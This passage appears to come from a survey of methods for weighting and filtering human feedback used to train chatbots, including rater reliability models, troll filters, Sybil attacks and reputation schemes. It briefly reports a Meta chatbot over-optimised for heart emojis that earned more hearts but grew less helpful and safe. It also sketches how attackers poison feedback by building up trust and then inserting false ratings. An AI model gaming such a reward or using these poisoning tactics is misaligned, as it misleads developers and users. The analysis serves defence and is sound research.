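Here π_A and π_B are the probabilities of A and B before anyone votes, pᵤ is rater u's accuracy, and sᵤ is +1 for a vote for A and −1 for a vote for B. Each vote therefore has a weight of log [pᵤ / (1 − pᵤ)], the rater's log-odds of being right.

A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of log 9, or 2.20. One who is right 60% of the time has a weight of log 1.5, or 0.41. If the first chooses A and two of the second kind choose B, a simple majority picks B. But if A and B were equally likely to begin with, the odds are 9 / 1.5² = 4 to 1 in favour of A, so A has an 80% chance of being right. It would take six of the weaker raters to outweigh the stronger one, since 1.5⁵ is about 7.6 and 1.5⁶ is about 11.4.

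A rater who is right half the time has a weight of zero, because their answers are no more informative than a coin toss. A rater who is right 30% of the time has a negative weight, −0.85, because the opposite of their answer is more likely to be true. A saboteur who always gives the wrong answer is as informative as a rater who is always right, as long as the company knows the answers are wrong.

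The result depends heavily on the raters judging independently. If the six weaker raters all copied one person, or used the same chatbot, their votes would provide only as much evidence as one vote, but the formula would count that evidence six times.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Usually the company knows neither the right answers nor the raters' accuracy. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates both together. It starts with a guess at the answers, uses that guess to estimate each rater's accuracy, then uses those estimates to revise the answers, and repeats the two steps.

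1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each rater's error rates.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer.
4. Re-estimate the error rates, counting each answer in proportion to its probability, and repeat until the numbers settle.

The full version keeps separate error rates for each true answer. Let Cᵤ(t, k) be the probability that rater u gives label k when the truth is t. This can capture a habit such as calling too many comparisons a tie, which a single accuracy figure would hide. Let πₜ be the overall share of comparisons whose true answer is t, and let yᵢᵤ be the label that rater u gave comparison i. The probability that the true answer to comparison i is t is then

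γᵢ(t) = πₜ · Πᵤ Cᵤ(t, yᵢᵤ) / Σₛ [πₛ · Πᵤ Cᵤ(s, yᵢᵤ)]

where Πᵤ means "multiply over everyone who rated comparison i", and the sum in the denominator runs over every possible answer s. The updates are

Cᵤ(t, k) = Σᵢ γᵢ(t) · [yᵢᵤ = k] / Σᵢ γᵢ(t)

πₜ = average of γᵢ(t) over all comparisons

In the first update, both sums run over the comparisons that rater u judged, and the square bracket is 1 if the rater gave label k and 0 otherwise. Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable under the model as before, so the procedure converges to a solution, though not necessarily the best one.

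In an invented example, Ann, Ben and Cara each judge the same 20 comparisons. All three agree on 12, Cara alone dissents on five, Ben alone on two and Ann alone on one. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the two options are equally likely and that each rater is equally accurate on both.

| Round | Ann's accuracy | Ben's accuracy | Cara's accuracy | Chance that Ben and Cara are right where Ann dissents |
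|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 59% |
| 2 | 95.2% | 88.8% | 71.9% | 51% |
| 3 | 95.6% | 88.3% | 71.4% | 47% |

The scores in the first row measure how well each rater agrees with the majority. By the third round, the method gives Ann's judgment more weight than the other two raters' combined, because her record elsewhere is better. That result isn't very reliable after only 20 comparisons, but with thousands of them the same reasoning can correct many majority votes.

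The method has no outside source of truth, so it cannot distinguish accurate raters from raters who merely agree with each other. If most of the raters on a set of questions share a mistake or collude, it will usually score them as accurate and the few honest dissenters as inaccurate. Gold questions would help because they supply some known answers.

Assuming that one true answer exists also leads the method to record differences in taste as errors. Suppose most raters prefer formal answers and one prefers casual ones. If enough comparisons depend on style, that rater's estimated accuracy could fall below 50%, and the method would then count their votes against the answers they chose. A company that uses such scores may therefore discount or reverse the votes of careful raters whose tastes are in the minority.

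### Putting reliability scores into preference tuning

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) builds the Dawid–Skene method into preference tuning. The resulting method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), first estimates whether the true preference is for one answer, the other or neither. It then drops the ties and trains on the rest, using the estimated preference instead of the majority vote.

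RGPO also gives each comparison a weight that depends on how far its raters agreed. A rater's reliability score qᵤ is the average probability of giving the correct label, taken over the three possible truths. Leaving out anyone who called a tie, let P be the share of the total reliability on one side. The agreement score is

s = 1 + P · log₂ P + (1 − P) · log₂ (1 − P)

This is 1 when all the raters agree and 0 when reliability divides evenly. The comparison's DPO loss is then multiplied by

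½ · [tanh(s / λ) + 1]

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from zero, and λ is a constant, normally 1.

Huang and colleagues describe the weight for contentious comparisons as minimal, but their formula gives an evenly split comparison a weight of 0.5 and a unanimous one about 0.88. A three-to-one vote among equally reliable raters gets 0.59. As written, the formula always produces a weight between 0.5 and 1, so no choice of λ can give a unanimous comparison more than twice the influence of an even split. They mention in an appendix normalizing the output to between 0 and 1, but it already falls within that range.

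The weight also leaves out some of the information from the first step. In the earlier example of one 90% rater against two 60% raters, the Dawid–Skene calculation gives the first rater's choice an 80% probability of being correct. If the raters' reliability scores are 0.9 and 0.6, the agreement score gives that choice only 43% of the vote, which is close to a tie, and the weight is about 0.51. The probability γ seems a more natural guide to how much to trust the estimated preference.

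The researchers tested RGPO on two public datasets. MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, and their selection from HelpSteer2 contains 11,824. They trained two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using DPO and two variants of it, SimPO and IPO. They measured how often each model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 scores and lowered the other four. Fifteen of the improvements were statistically significant, ten of them in models trained with SimPO.

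RGPO looks especially good when added to SimPO because SimPO alone sometimes failed badly. On HelpSteer2, SimPO alone cut one model's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. Adding RGPO raised the score to 26.1%, which was still lower than before training.

The results for DPO are more modest but easier to interpret. These are for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref:

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
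|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without labels the raters were unsure of | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid–Skene preferences only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the benefit comes from estimating preferences better, partly by discarding more of them. RGPO classed 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, while the ordinary method classed 12% as ties. On Arena-Hard, just dropping the labels that raters had marked as unsure or guesses gave about half of the full gain.

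The researchers also tried a harsher weighting, using s itself as the weight, which gave even splits zero weight. The model then scored about the same as with ordinary DPO. The smaller weights also weakened training overall, which may partly explain this, but the result fits OpenAI's earlier finding that doubtful labels still have some value.

It is less clear that scoring individual people helped. HelpSteer2 does not identify who gave each rating, so Huang and colleagues treated all the ratings listed first as coming from one person, all those listed second as coming from another, and so on. They found systematic differences between the positions, but these scores don't measure individual raters, because one position may contain ratings from several people. Only MultiPref tests the method as intended. Most of its lowest-scoring raters had labelled very few comparisons, so the method may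 have had too little evidence to judge them. A company that dismissed everyone with a low score would risk losing many good raters.

### When a rater's reliability changes

The standard method gives each rater fixed error rates, although accuracy can fall as people get tired. Suppose a rater is 90% accurate in the morning and 60% accurate in the afternoon, and judges equally many answers in each. Their average accuracy is 75%, which gives every vote a weight of 1.10. That is half the correct weight for the morning votes and nearly three times the correct weight for the afternoon votes. Scoring each session separately would fix this but leave less data for each score.

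Much annotation work involves disturbing material, low pay and heavy quotas. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under this strain may come to prefer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

Hiring more raters would not remove the shift caused by strain. If a fraction f of judgements come from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of preferring an answer by δ, the overall preference moves by f · δ. In one illustration, 20% of judgements shift by 15 percentage points, which moves the overall preference by three points. In a reward model, moving a preference from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the difference in reward between the two answers. Reinforcement learning can then magnify the effect. In an idealized version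 of RLHF, it multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12 / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. (This λ is unrelated to the one in RGPO.) With a penalty of 0.1, the odds would more than triple.

If most raters on a question were under strain, Dawid–Skene would not catch the shift in their judgments, and might mark down the few who were not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this shift as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it, and acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of it in preference data. The little relevant evidence from OpenAI's summarization project points the other way. OpenAI repeatedly asked its raters to compare the same two kinds of summary, and their preferences stayed roughly constant. But the summaries were of posts and news, so this is a weak test of how distressing material affects people.

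### Do consistent answers express real preferences?

Because preferences differ, a company may want to compare raters with themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose showing some comparisons to the same person twice. They assume that a rater judges a fraction η of comparisons carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then

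½ + η(1 − δ) / 2

where δ allows for careful raters who sometimes change their minds. (It is not the δ in the previous calculation.) The chance of agreeing with an expert is ½ + ηc / 2, where c measures how strongly the rater's and the expert's tastes coincide.

With close calls, c is small. For example, c is about 0.2 if the rater and the expert each choose the more popular answer 72% of the time. A fully careful rater would then agree with the expert 60% of the time, and one who was careful on only 80% of comparisons would agree 58% of the time. Telling them apart with a 5% error rate in each direction would take about 6,500 checks. If δ is 0.1, the same two raters would repeat their own answers 95% and 86% of the time, and about 110 repeated questions would be enough.

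Even a perfect expert test, which used the true popularity of every answer, would need 100 to 500 checks per rater on three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined. They point out that a company that could pay experts for that many checks could hire them to do the rating instead.

Consistency can be misleading too. A rater who always favours the same brand, or always picks the longer answer without reading either, would easily pass a consistency check. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that two consistent raters may be answering different questions, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean supportive.

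They also question whether there is always a preference to measure. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The person presumably had no strong view about a chatbot saying hello, but the task required a number. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful requests. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since most of the PluriHarms pairs differed in meaning as well as wording.

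In PluriHarms, filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, mostly because the less consistent raters tended to see less harm. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data. But the rating scale itself could produce some of the pattern, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In either case, a developer who filters for consistency may end up with a stricter model without intending to. The researchers leave open whether the filtering would improve a reward model.

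### Paying raters to be careful

A company can also use its measurements to set pay. The simplest scheme is a base wage plus a bonus for anyone who passes a quality test. Both groups led by Liu study this as a problem of hidden effort. The company sees the labels but not how much care went into them, and the rater weighs the money against the work.

Checking more answers helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest, because raters adjust their effort to the test. If the company checks so many answers that a careful rater is almost certain to pass, that rater can ease off a little and still expect the bonus. Raters therefore drift towards the pass mark, where chance has the most effect on whether they pass.

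Liu, Wang and colleagues compare the all-or-nothing bonus with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. They calculate how far the company falls short of what it could achieve by observing effort directly. With n checked answers, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for proportional pay. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 would cut the shortfall about 14-fold with the bonus and 100-fold with proportional pay. No other scheme makes the shortfall shrink faster than 1/n under their assumptions, which include that raters can adjust their effort smoothly.

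These theorems assume idealized workers. The 90-person experiment showed that realistic gold questions are better at identifying careful raters, but it did not show that bonuses make people more careful. Either kind of payment could also backfire if the company measures quality by agreement with other people, since raters would then earn more by guessing the popular answer than by reporting their own view. OpenAI's summarization project instead paid raters by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed. This gave them less reason to rush, though OpenAI still required new raters to meet a minimum speed.

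## How can users be scored when each has a different conversation?

Hired raters can judge the same answer, so a company can measure how often they agree. Chatbot users rarely rate the same answer, because each conversation produces its own. The Dawid–Skene method doesn't work with only one rating per answer. It starts from the majority vote, and a single vote is always the majority, so every rater appears to be right every time. Huang and colleagues' method, which builds on Dawid–Skene, has the same limitation.

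### Using a model as the second rater

A developer can instead compare each person with a model. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar developed this idea for image labels in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017). They train a model on all the raw labels, treat its predictions as provisional answers, and count how often each worker disagrees with them. Then they retrain the model, giving more weight to labels from workers who seem accurate. This works if the model learns the pattern most labels share without fitting the random errors, because a careful worker will then agree with it more often than one who guesses.

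Suppose there are two equally common labels and the method estimates that a worker is right with probability p. The worker's label then contributes

p · ℓ(label given) + (1 − p) · ℓ(other label)

to the training loss. If p is 0.9, the label given counts nine times as much as the other one. If p is 0.5, both count equally, so the worker has no effect on which label the model favours.

Khetan and colleagues also studied whether to spend a fixed budget on one label each for many images or on several labels each for fewer. In their theoretical analysis, one label each is best if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. This result is encouraging for live feedback, which usually arrives as one rating per answer. But the method needs many labels from each worker. In one test, its results nearly matched those of a model that was given every worker's true accuracy, but each of the 100 simulated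 workers had labelled about 500 of the 50,000 images, and few people will rate that many chatbot answers.

### Scoring users by their disagreements

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, adapted the idea to users who mislabel things on purpose. In their setting, users supply messages and label each one safe or unsafe, and a classifier has to learn the difference. The researchers, all of them at Meta, call honest users "helpers" and the others "trolls". Their filters work as follows:

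1. Split the labelled messages into several parts.
2. Hold out one part, train a classifier on the rest, and use it to predict the held-out labels. Repeat this for every part.
3. Compare the predictions with the users' labels and remove the suspicious ones.
4. Train the final classifier on the remaining data.

The simplest version of step 3 removes every label that disagrees with the prediction. Per-user removal instead drops all of a user's labels if too many of them disagree. A third version does both, first dropping the worst users and then the remaining suspicious labels.

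Pooling the evidence by user makes it easier to tell helpers from trolls. Suppose, as an invented example, that the classifier disagrees with 20% of a helper's labels and 70% of a troll's. If the developer judges each person on one label, it will mistake 20% of helpers for trolls and 30% of trolls for helpers. If each person gives ten labels and the developer removes anyone with at least five disagreements, those error rates fall to about 3% and 5%. Pooling doesn't help when a user has given only one label, or none, as with a new account.

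Ju and colleagues also propose a softer score that combines a label with the user's record. Let f(x) be the probability that the classifier assigns to the label the user chose for message x. The score is

score(x) = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · (average of f over the same user's other labels)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the label itself counts. The developer removes labels whose scores fall below a threshold.

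Suppose α and the threshold are both 0.5. A user whose other labels average 0.9 gives a surprising label with f(x) = 0.4. The label's score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, so the developer keeps it. The same label from a user whose other labels average 0.2 scores 0.30, so the developer drops it.

In this formula, setting α to 1 ignores the user's record, although the paper's discussion of its results says that α = 0 does so. The confusion may come from another version of the score. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a report by many of the same researchers, describes adding α times the sum of the user's other scores, so α = 0 would ignore the record. The average seems the better choice, because a sum can favor users who give many labels over users who give good ones. Twenty doubtful labels scoring 0.4 each add up to 8, more than the 4.5 from five good labels scoring 0.9 each.

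The soft score protects honest people who occasionally disagree with the classifier, but it also lets an attacker build up trust and then use it to get false labels accepted. A false label with f(x) = 0.2 looks suspicious on its own, but if the user's other labels average 0.9, it scores 0.55 and is kept. The attacks that Hillel and colleagues tested needed false ratings on only one subject, so an attacker could rate everything else honestly.

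### How well the filters worked

To compare these methods, Ju and colleagues built a benchmark called SafetyMix. They took real messages with known labels and assigned them to simulated users, about ten messages each. Each training set had only 200 messages, so it represented about 20 users, half of them trolls in the main tests. The standard troll flipped 80% of the labels. This table gives the final classifier's error rate, where guessing would give 50%:

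| Filter | No trolls | Trolls flip most labels | Trolls label mostly at random | Trolls mark everything safe | Trolls submit only subtle unsafe text, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| By example | 5% | 19% | 8% | 20% | 31% |
| By user | 6% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 38% |
| By user and example | 5% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 28% |
| Soft score | 4% | 15% | 9% | 17% | 30% |
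| Perfect knowledge of the trolls' data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Against standard trolls, filtering by user and example removed most of the avoidable damage. Even with perfect knowledge, the error rate was 8%, because removing the trolls' data left less to learn from. Removing whole users did worse than removing individual examples, partly because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels. The results therefore favour using a person's record alongside the evidence about each label, and give little support for banning people who disagree too often.

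The best filter caught 83% of the standard trolls' bad examples, but its precision was only 54%, so nearly half of the examples it removed were good. The classifier still improved because removing the bad labels helped more than losing good ones hurt. That trade-off suits a developer who cares only about average accuracy, but it would be harder to defend to the users whose feedback was removed.

Every user-based filter made things worse when the trolls were what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who submit only subtle unsafe text and mark it safe. The helpers in this test used ordinary language, so the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse. A classifier trained on that data was unlikely to contradict the trolls' labels, and the soft score caught only 7% of their examples.

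That cannot be the whole explanation, because removing whole users caught 63% of the gaslight trolls' examples without removing any good ones, yet it produced the highest error rate, 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that the subtle text and the lopsided labels are part of the problem, but they do not explain this result. The experiments are also small and date from 2022, and they used a classifier with 128 million parameters. A modern model would probably recognize more of the abuse from its earlier training, but it might do no better on a subject where it had no independent knowledge.

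### When trolls are the majority

As with hired raters, users can mislead the classifier if most of them make the same mistakes, and it will then tend to mark the honest users as suspicious.

Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, suggests creating overlap on purpose. In his simulation, the developer shows each of 200 messages to five of 50 users, so each person labels 20 messages on average, five times as many as without overlap. Latent class analysis, a method related to Dawid–Skene, then sorts the messages into two groups using only the pattern of labels. The safe group cannot be identified from the labels alone, so Ilagan assumes it is the larger one, which is reasonable if the chatbot behaves well most of the time.

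The method remained highly accurate when 90% of users were trolls who flipped 95% of their labels, because it could correct for this by inverting their labels. But when the same share of users labelled almost everything at random, accuracy was poor and sometimes lower than with a majority vote. Attackers who knew about the method could therefore ruin the data by answering at random, though this would not let them teach the model a particular falsehood.

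Ilagan did not have the computing resources to run Ju and colleagues' filter for a direct comparison. Overlap would mean extra work for users, and some would be reading messages from other people's conversations, which raises privacy problems. A developer could reduce both by sending only some answers for a second opinion, or by using hired raters.

### What happened with a real chatbot

Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a public website in August 2022. Ju and colleagues tested their soft score on 527 messages that people sent it in 81 conversations. Crowdworkers labeled the poor responses among these messages, and the researchers checked how well each method found them. Considering a user's other messages worked better than judging each message alone.

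The experiment showed that someone who sends one bad message is likely to send another, which supports pooling by user. It did not test whether such people also give dishonest ratings, because the people in these conversations had not labelled anything. The researchers instead replaced f(x) with a safety classifier's score for each message.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) provides better evidence on that question. It describes a follow-up project in which Xu, Ju and colleagues trained BlenderBot 3x on data from the public website. They classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. Then they had crowdworkers judge some of the chatbot's answers and compared those judgments with users' ratings.

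In ordinary conversations, the crowdworkers approved 91.7% of the answers that users had liked and 84.8% of the unrated ones. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 80.9% and 76.6%. The crowdworkers approved only 38.8% of the answers that users had marked as off topic in ordinary conversations, and 35.6% in adversarial ones. Many people who abused the chatbot evidently still rated it honestly, so a developer who ignored all rude users would lose a lot of useful feedback.

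Xu and colleagues also trained reward models to predict whether crowdworkers would approve an answer. The reward models had about 400 million parameters, far fewer than the chatbot.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 94,428 user ratings | 80.7% |
| User ratings, after removing users who often disagreed with a model | 82.0% |
| 22,928 crowdworker ratings | 88.8% |
| Crowdworker ratings and filtered user ratings | 89.2% |

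Filtering by user added 1.3 percentage points, while replacing the user ratings with a quarter as many paid ratings added 8.1. The comparison favours the paid ratings somewhat, because the test used crowdworkers' judgements. Filtering helped much less here than in SafetyMix, where half the users were trolls. If most feedback is already honest, removing the worst users cannot help much.

Crowdworkers approved 94.4% of responses from the final chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, up from 85.3% for its predecessor. But the user filter had a limited role. The researchers used the reward model and a safety classifier to sort the chatbot's past answers into good and bad examples, then discarded good examples from conversations with users who had produced unsafe text. They did not train a version of the full chatbot without this last step, so its effect is unknown.

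### More recent systems

Some of Meta's later work has relied on other defences. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart emoji. Users rarely give one to a refusal, even when refusing is right. The researchers used a safety classifier to filter out data that rewarded unsafe answers, but this made little difference. They decided against major filtering, kept the adversarial examples, and used a separate safety reward to counteract them.

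The chatbot version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them in a live test, but it scored worse on helpfulness and safety. Too much training on this reward also produced messages such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A separate safety reward is a useful defence because it can discourage dangerous answers whoever asked for them, but it would be unlikely to catch a harmless-sounding falsehood, such as a claim about an invented animal.

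Another recent method uses predictions to correct people's ratings without deciding whether to trust them. Some people give most answers 80 out of 100, while others rarely go above 60. A filter based on disagreement could mistake a harsh but honest rater for a troll. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, instead estimates how each person uses the scale:

person's score = slope × reward model's prediction + offset

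The offset measures how harsh or generous a person's scores are, and the slope measures how strongly those scores respond to the reward model's estimate of quality. Because estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, the method moves each person's slope and offset towards the average, more so for people with less data. Among 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset, this reduced the typical error in predicting their scores by 8.58% compared with using one scale for everyone. Separate estimates for each person without this adjustment reduced it by 7.02%.

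A slope near zero could mean that someone is rating carelessly, and a negative slope could mean that they are reversing their ratings. After the adjustment, only one person in Raj's study had a negative slope. But an honest person whose values differ from those reflected in the reward model could also have a low slope, so the slope isn't a reliable measure of honesty.

### What if the model is wrong?

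All the filters that compare users with a model are partly circular. The developer wants feedback to correct the model's mistakes, but the filters treat disagreement with a model as a reason to discard the feedback.

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, a user is right 80% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. If they disagree about whether a message is safe, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the user is

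(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

So nearly a third of the labels that an example-based filter removes from this user would be corrections. For an expert who is right 95% of the time, the figure is 68%, and the filter would do more harm than good. Pooling by user would not necessarily solve this, because someone who mostly rates answers on the subject that the model understands least will build up a poor record by correcting the model.

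A better model makes fewer mistakes, so a smaller share of its disagreements with users will be useful corrections. But those corrections may matter more, since they concern the mistakes that remain. When a model is trained repeatedly on live feedback, the filter could also preserve these mistakes from one round to the next. Ju and colleagues did not test repeated training, and acknowledge that errors might build up or correct themselves.

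Jin and colleagues used a filter of this kind in research at Meta. When their system rewrote an answer in response to a user's complaint, they discarded the rewrite if a reward model scored it below the original. This protects the chatbot from harmful suggestions, but it also discards any improvement that the reward model wrongly scores lower.

### Can models recognize good feedback?

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested whether this is a serious problem. They used a language model to insert errors into answers to 500 difficult questions, for instance by reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. They then asked models to improve the faulty answers, with or without simulated feedback explaining how to fix the error.

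A large model fixed the error in 95.6% of cases with feedback and 86.3% without it. A model with 8 billion parameters fixed it in 77.9% of cases with feedback and 42.7% without. Telling the models only that something was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, still raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points for the large model and 10.3 for the small one.

Next, the researchers selected the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, and had a stronger model judge the two revisions. This judge chose the correct one in 80.9% of the small model's cases but only 54.6% of the large model's. The remaining 45.4% includes ties as well as cases where it chose the faulty one. A filter that relied on this judge would still miss many valuable corrections.

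The judge's mistakes were related to what the models could do by themselves. In a further test, the large model judged the small model's revisions. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the error without help, and 72.2% where it needed feedback. This pattern makes the circularity worrying, because a model is worse at recognizing feedback when it most needs it.

The paper's title is an overstatement, however. The judge preferred the original answers to the faulty versions at least 96.6% of the time, so it could detect the errors when little else had changed. It had more trouble comparing two full revisions, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs that improvements in style distracted it. A filter might do better if the developer kept each correction small and left the rest of the answer unchanged.

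The researchers also tested 1,000 examples from real conversations. With feedback, the large model resolved 89% of complaints, up from 70%, and the small one resolved 53%, up from 26%. Where only the revision made with feedback had resolved the complaint, the judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. These results are harder to interpret because the test mainly measured whether a revision did what the user had asked. A model that had seen the request was bound to do better, even if the request was mistaken. Human checks also agreed poorly with the automated verdicts, with a kappa of 0.24. And the examples came only from the 47.9% of feedback that a model had judged should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

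These findings cast doubt on some earlier evidence against user feedback. Liu and colleagues compared rewrites of answers that had drawn complaints on LMSYS. A reward model scored the version that used the complaint higher only 19% of the time, but this rose to 48% when the model was given the complaint. The 19% figure may therefore reflect the reward model more than the feedback. It is less clear whether the same problem explains the lower benchmark scores of the models they trained on such rewrites.

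Showing the filter what the user said could reduce the circularity, but it would also let attackers try to mislead the filter. Don-Yehiya and colleagues wrote their simulated feedback to be correct and did not train any models on the results. Their experiment shows that filters can discard good feedback, but not that developers can safely accept everything the filters reject.

It is safer to have someone check a sample of the disputed ratings before discarding them. Even a fairly small number of checks may be valuable. In BlenderBot 3x's validation tests, a reward model trained on 1,931 crowdworker ratings reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for one trained on tens of thousands of user ratings.

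## How much influence should a new account have?

A new account has no record to score, so the developer has to choose its source weight without any evidence. Giving new accounts much weight lets an attacker who loses one open another and carry on, but giving them none means ignoring honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied online communities where anyone can start again under a new name. They found that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers, including honest ones, "pay their dues" by putting up with poor treatment from members who already have good reputations.

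### Why averages fail when accounts are cheap

In a Sybil attack, one attacker acts through many fake accounts. Counting every user once doesn't protect against this, because the developer is counting accounts, not people. If 200 honest people have rated answers about a certain bank, an attacker with 300 accounts has 60% of the votes on that subject, even if millions of people use the chatbot for other things. Taking the median instead of the mean would not help, because most of the votes are fake.

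In *DSybil* (2009), Yu, Shi and colleagues estimated the size of the problem for sites that recommend items such as news stories. On average, perhaps 1% or 0.1% of honest users vote on any one item. An attacker with 100,000 hijacked computers and one account on each could therefore match the honest vote on a site with 10 million to 100 million honest users.

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), asked whether a computer network without a central authority to confirm identities could stop one attacker from posing as many members. Members could make each newcomer solve a puzzle that takes computing power. But an attacker whose machine is 1,000 times as powerful as the weakest honest member's can pass as 1,000 people, and if the tests happen at different times, one machine can pass any number of them. Members could instead vouch for each other. But if five vouchers are enough, an attacker with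 five accepted accounts can use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that these "Sybil attacks" are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions.

A company that runs a chatbot can act as that authority, so Douceur's result does not rule out a solution. But the company has to tie accounts to people, which takes more than an email address, and attackers can also buy verified accounts.

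### Saving up a reputation and spending it

The simplest reputation score is the share of an account's past acts that were good. To avoid judging a new account on a single act, the developer can start it with a few imaginary ones. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a version of this for AI agents that share a store of notes. Each agent starts with two good acts and one bad one, so its score is

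(2 + good acts) / (3 + all acts)

A new agent scores 2/3. After 100 good acts it scores 102/103, or 0.99. If it then turns bad, its score after b bad acts is 102 / (103 + b), which falls below one half after 102 bad acts. By default, SuperLocalMemory blocks agents that score below 0.3, which would take 238 bad acts. An attacker can therefore build up a high score and then do a lot of harm before being blocked. Hillel and colleagues needed only 100 to 200 poisoned ratings for their attack.

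Bhardwaj tested agents that behaved normally for 100 operations and then began to contradict what was already in the store. Their trust fell from 0.902 to 0.249. If every act had counted equally, it would have fallen from 0.99 to about 0.50, so the test evidently gave some acts more weight than others. The paper also describes a different rule, in which every agent starts at 1 and each new signal counts for less as the agent's history grows. This rule helps an attacker who builds up a good record first. If scores cannot rise above 1, a new agent would fall below 0.3 after 27 pieces of flagged content, while one with 1,000 good acts could have nearly 290 pieces flagged before falling that far.

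One remedy is to give old behaviour less weight. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) traces this idea to the beta reputation system, which scores people by counts like these. If the developer multiplies both counts by 0.95 before adding each new act, then after 100 good acts it takes only 14 bad ones to bring the score below one half.

Forgetting shortens the burst of bad behaviour, but it also lets the attacker regain trust. After those 14 bad acts, 32 good ones would raise the score above 0.9 again. An account that alternates between good and bad acts can keep its score near one half indefinitely, with or without forgetting. The developer could make trust easier to lose than to gain, but Prost points out that this works only if new identities are hard or expensive to obtain. Otherwise the attacker abandons the damaged account and opens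 a new one.

Counting acts also ignores how much each one mattered. An attacker can perform 100 good acts by agreeing with answers that everyone already likes, then use the resulting trust to spread a lie about a bank. Prost proposes rating authors by their weakest score across several measures, so that a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another. In simulations, this made networks of fake accounts lose rank when they grew beyond a small scale, but it also made the ranking of honest accounts a poorer guide to the quality of their work.

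### An allowance that raters have to earn

Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, measure good and bad acts by their effects. Their method is for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict how much a person will like an item, such as a film. It gives each rater a balance that limits how far that rater can change the predictions made for that person.

1. Each new rater starts with a tiny balance, c/n. The developer chooses n, the number of fake accounts to withstand, and c, the total damage to tolerate.
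2. When a rating arrives, the system notes its current prediction for Alice and works out what the prediction would be if the rating counted fully.
3. It moves the prediction only part of the way, so that even if the rating is as wrong as possible, the harm cannot exceed the rater's balance.
4. Once Alice has rated the film herself, the system compares the prediction's error before and after the other person's rating.
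5. If the rating reduced the error, the system adds the reduction to the rater's balance. If it increased the error, the system subtracts the increase.

A simple rule for the third step is

new prediction = old prediction + β · (full prediction − old prediction)

where β is the rater's balance, or 1 if the balance is larger. Let predictions and verdicts run from 0 to 1, and let the error be the square of the gap between them. Moving a fraction β of the way can then raise the error by at most β, so no rater can lose more than they have.

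Suppose the rater's balance is 0.001, the current prediction is 0.5 and the rating would move it to 0.9 at full strength. The limiter moves the prediction to 0.5004 instead. If Alice loves the film and gives it a 1, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.2496, and the rater's balance rises to 0.0014. If she gives it a 0, the balance drops to 0.0006.

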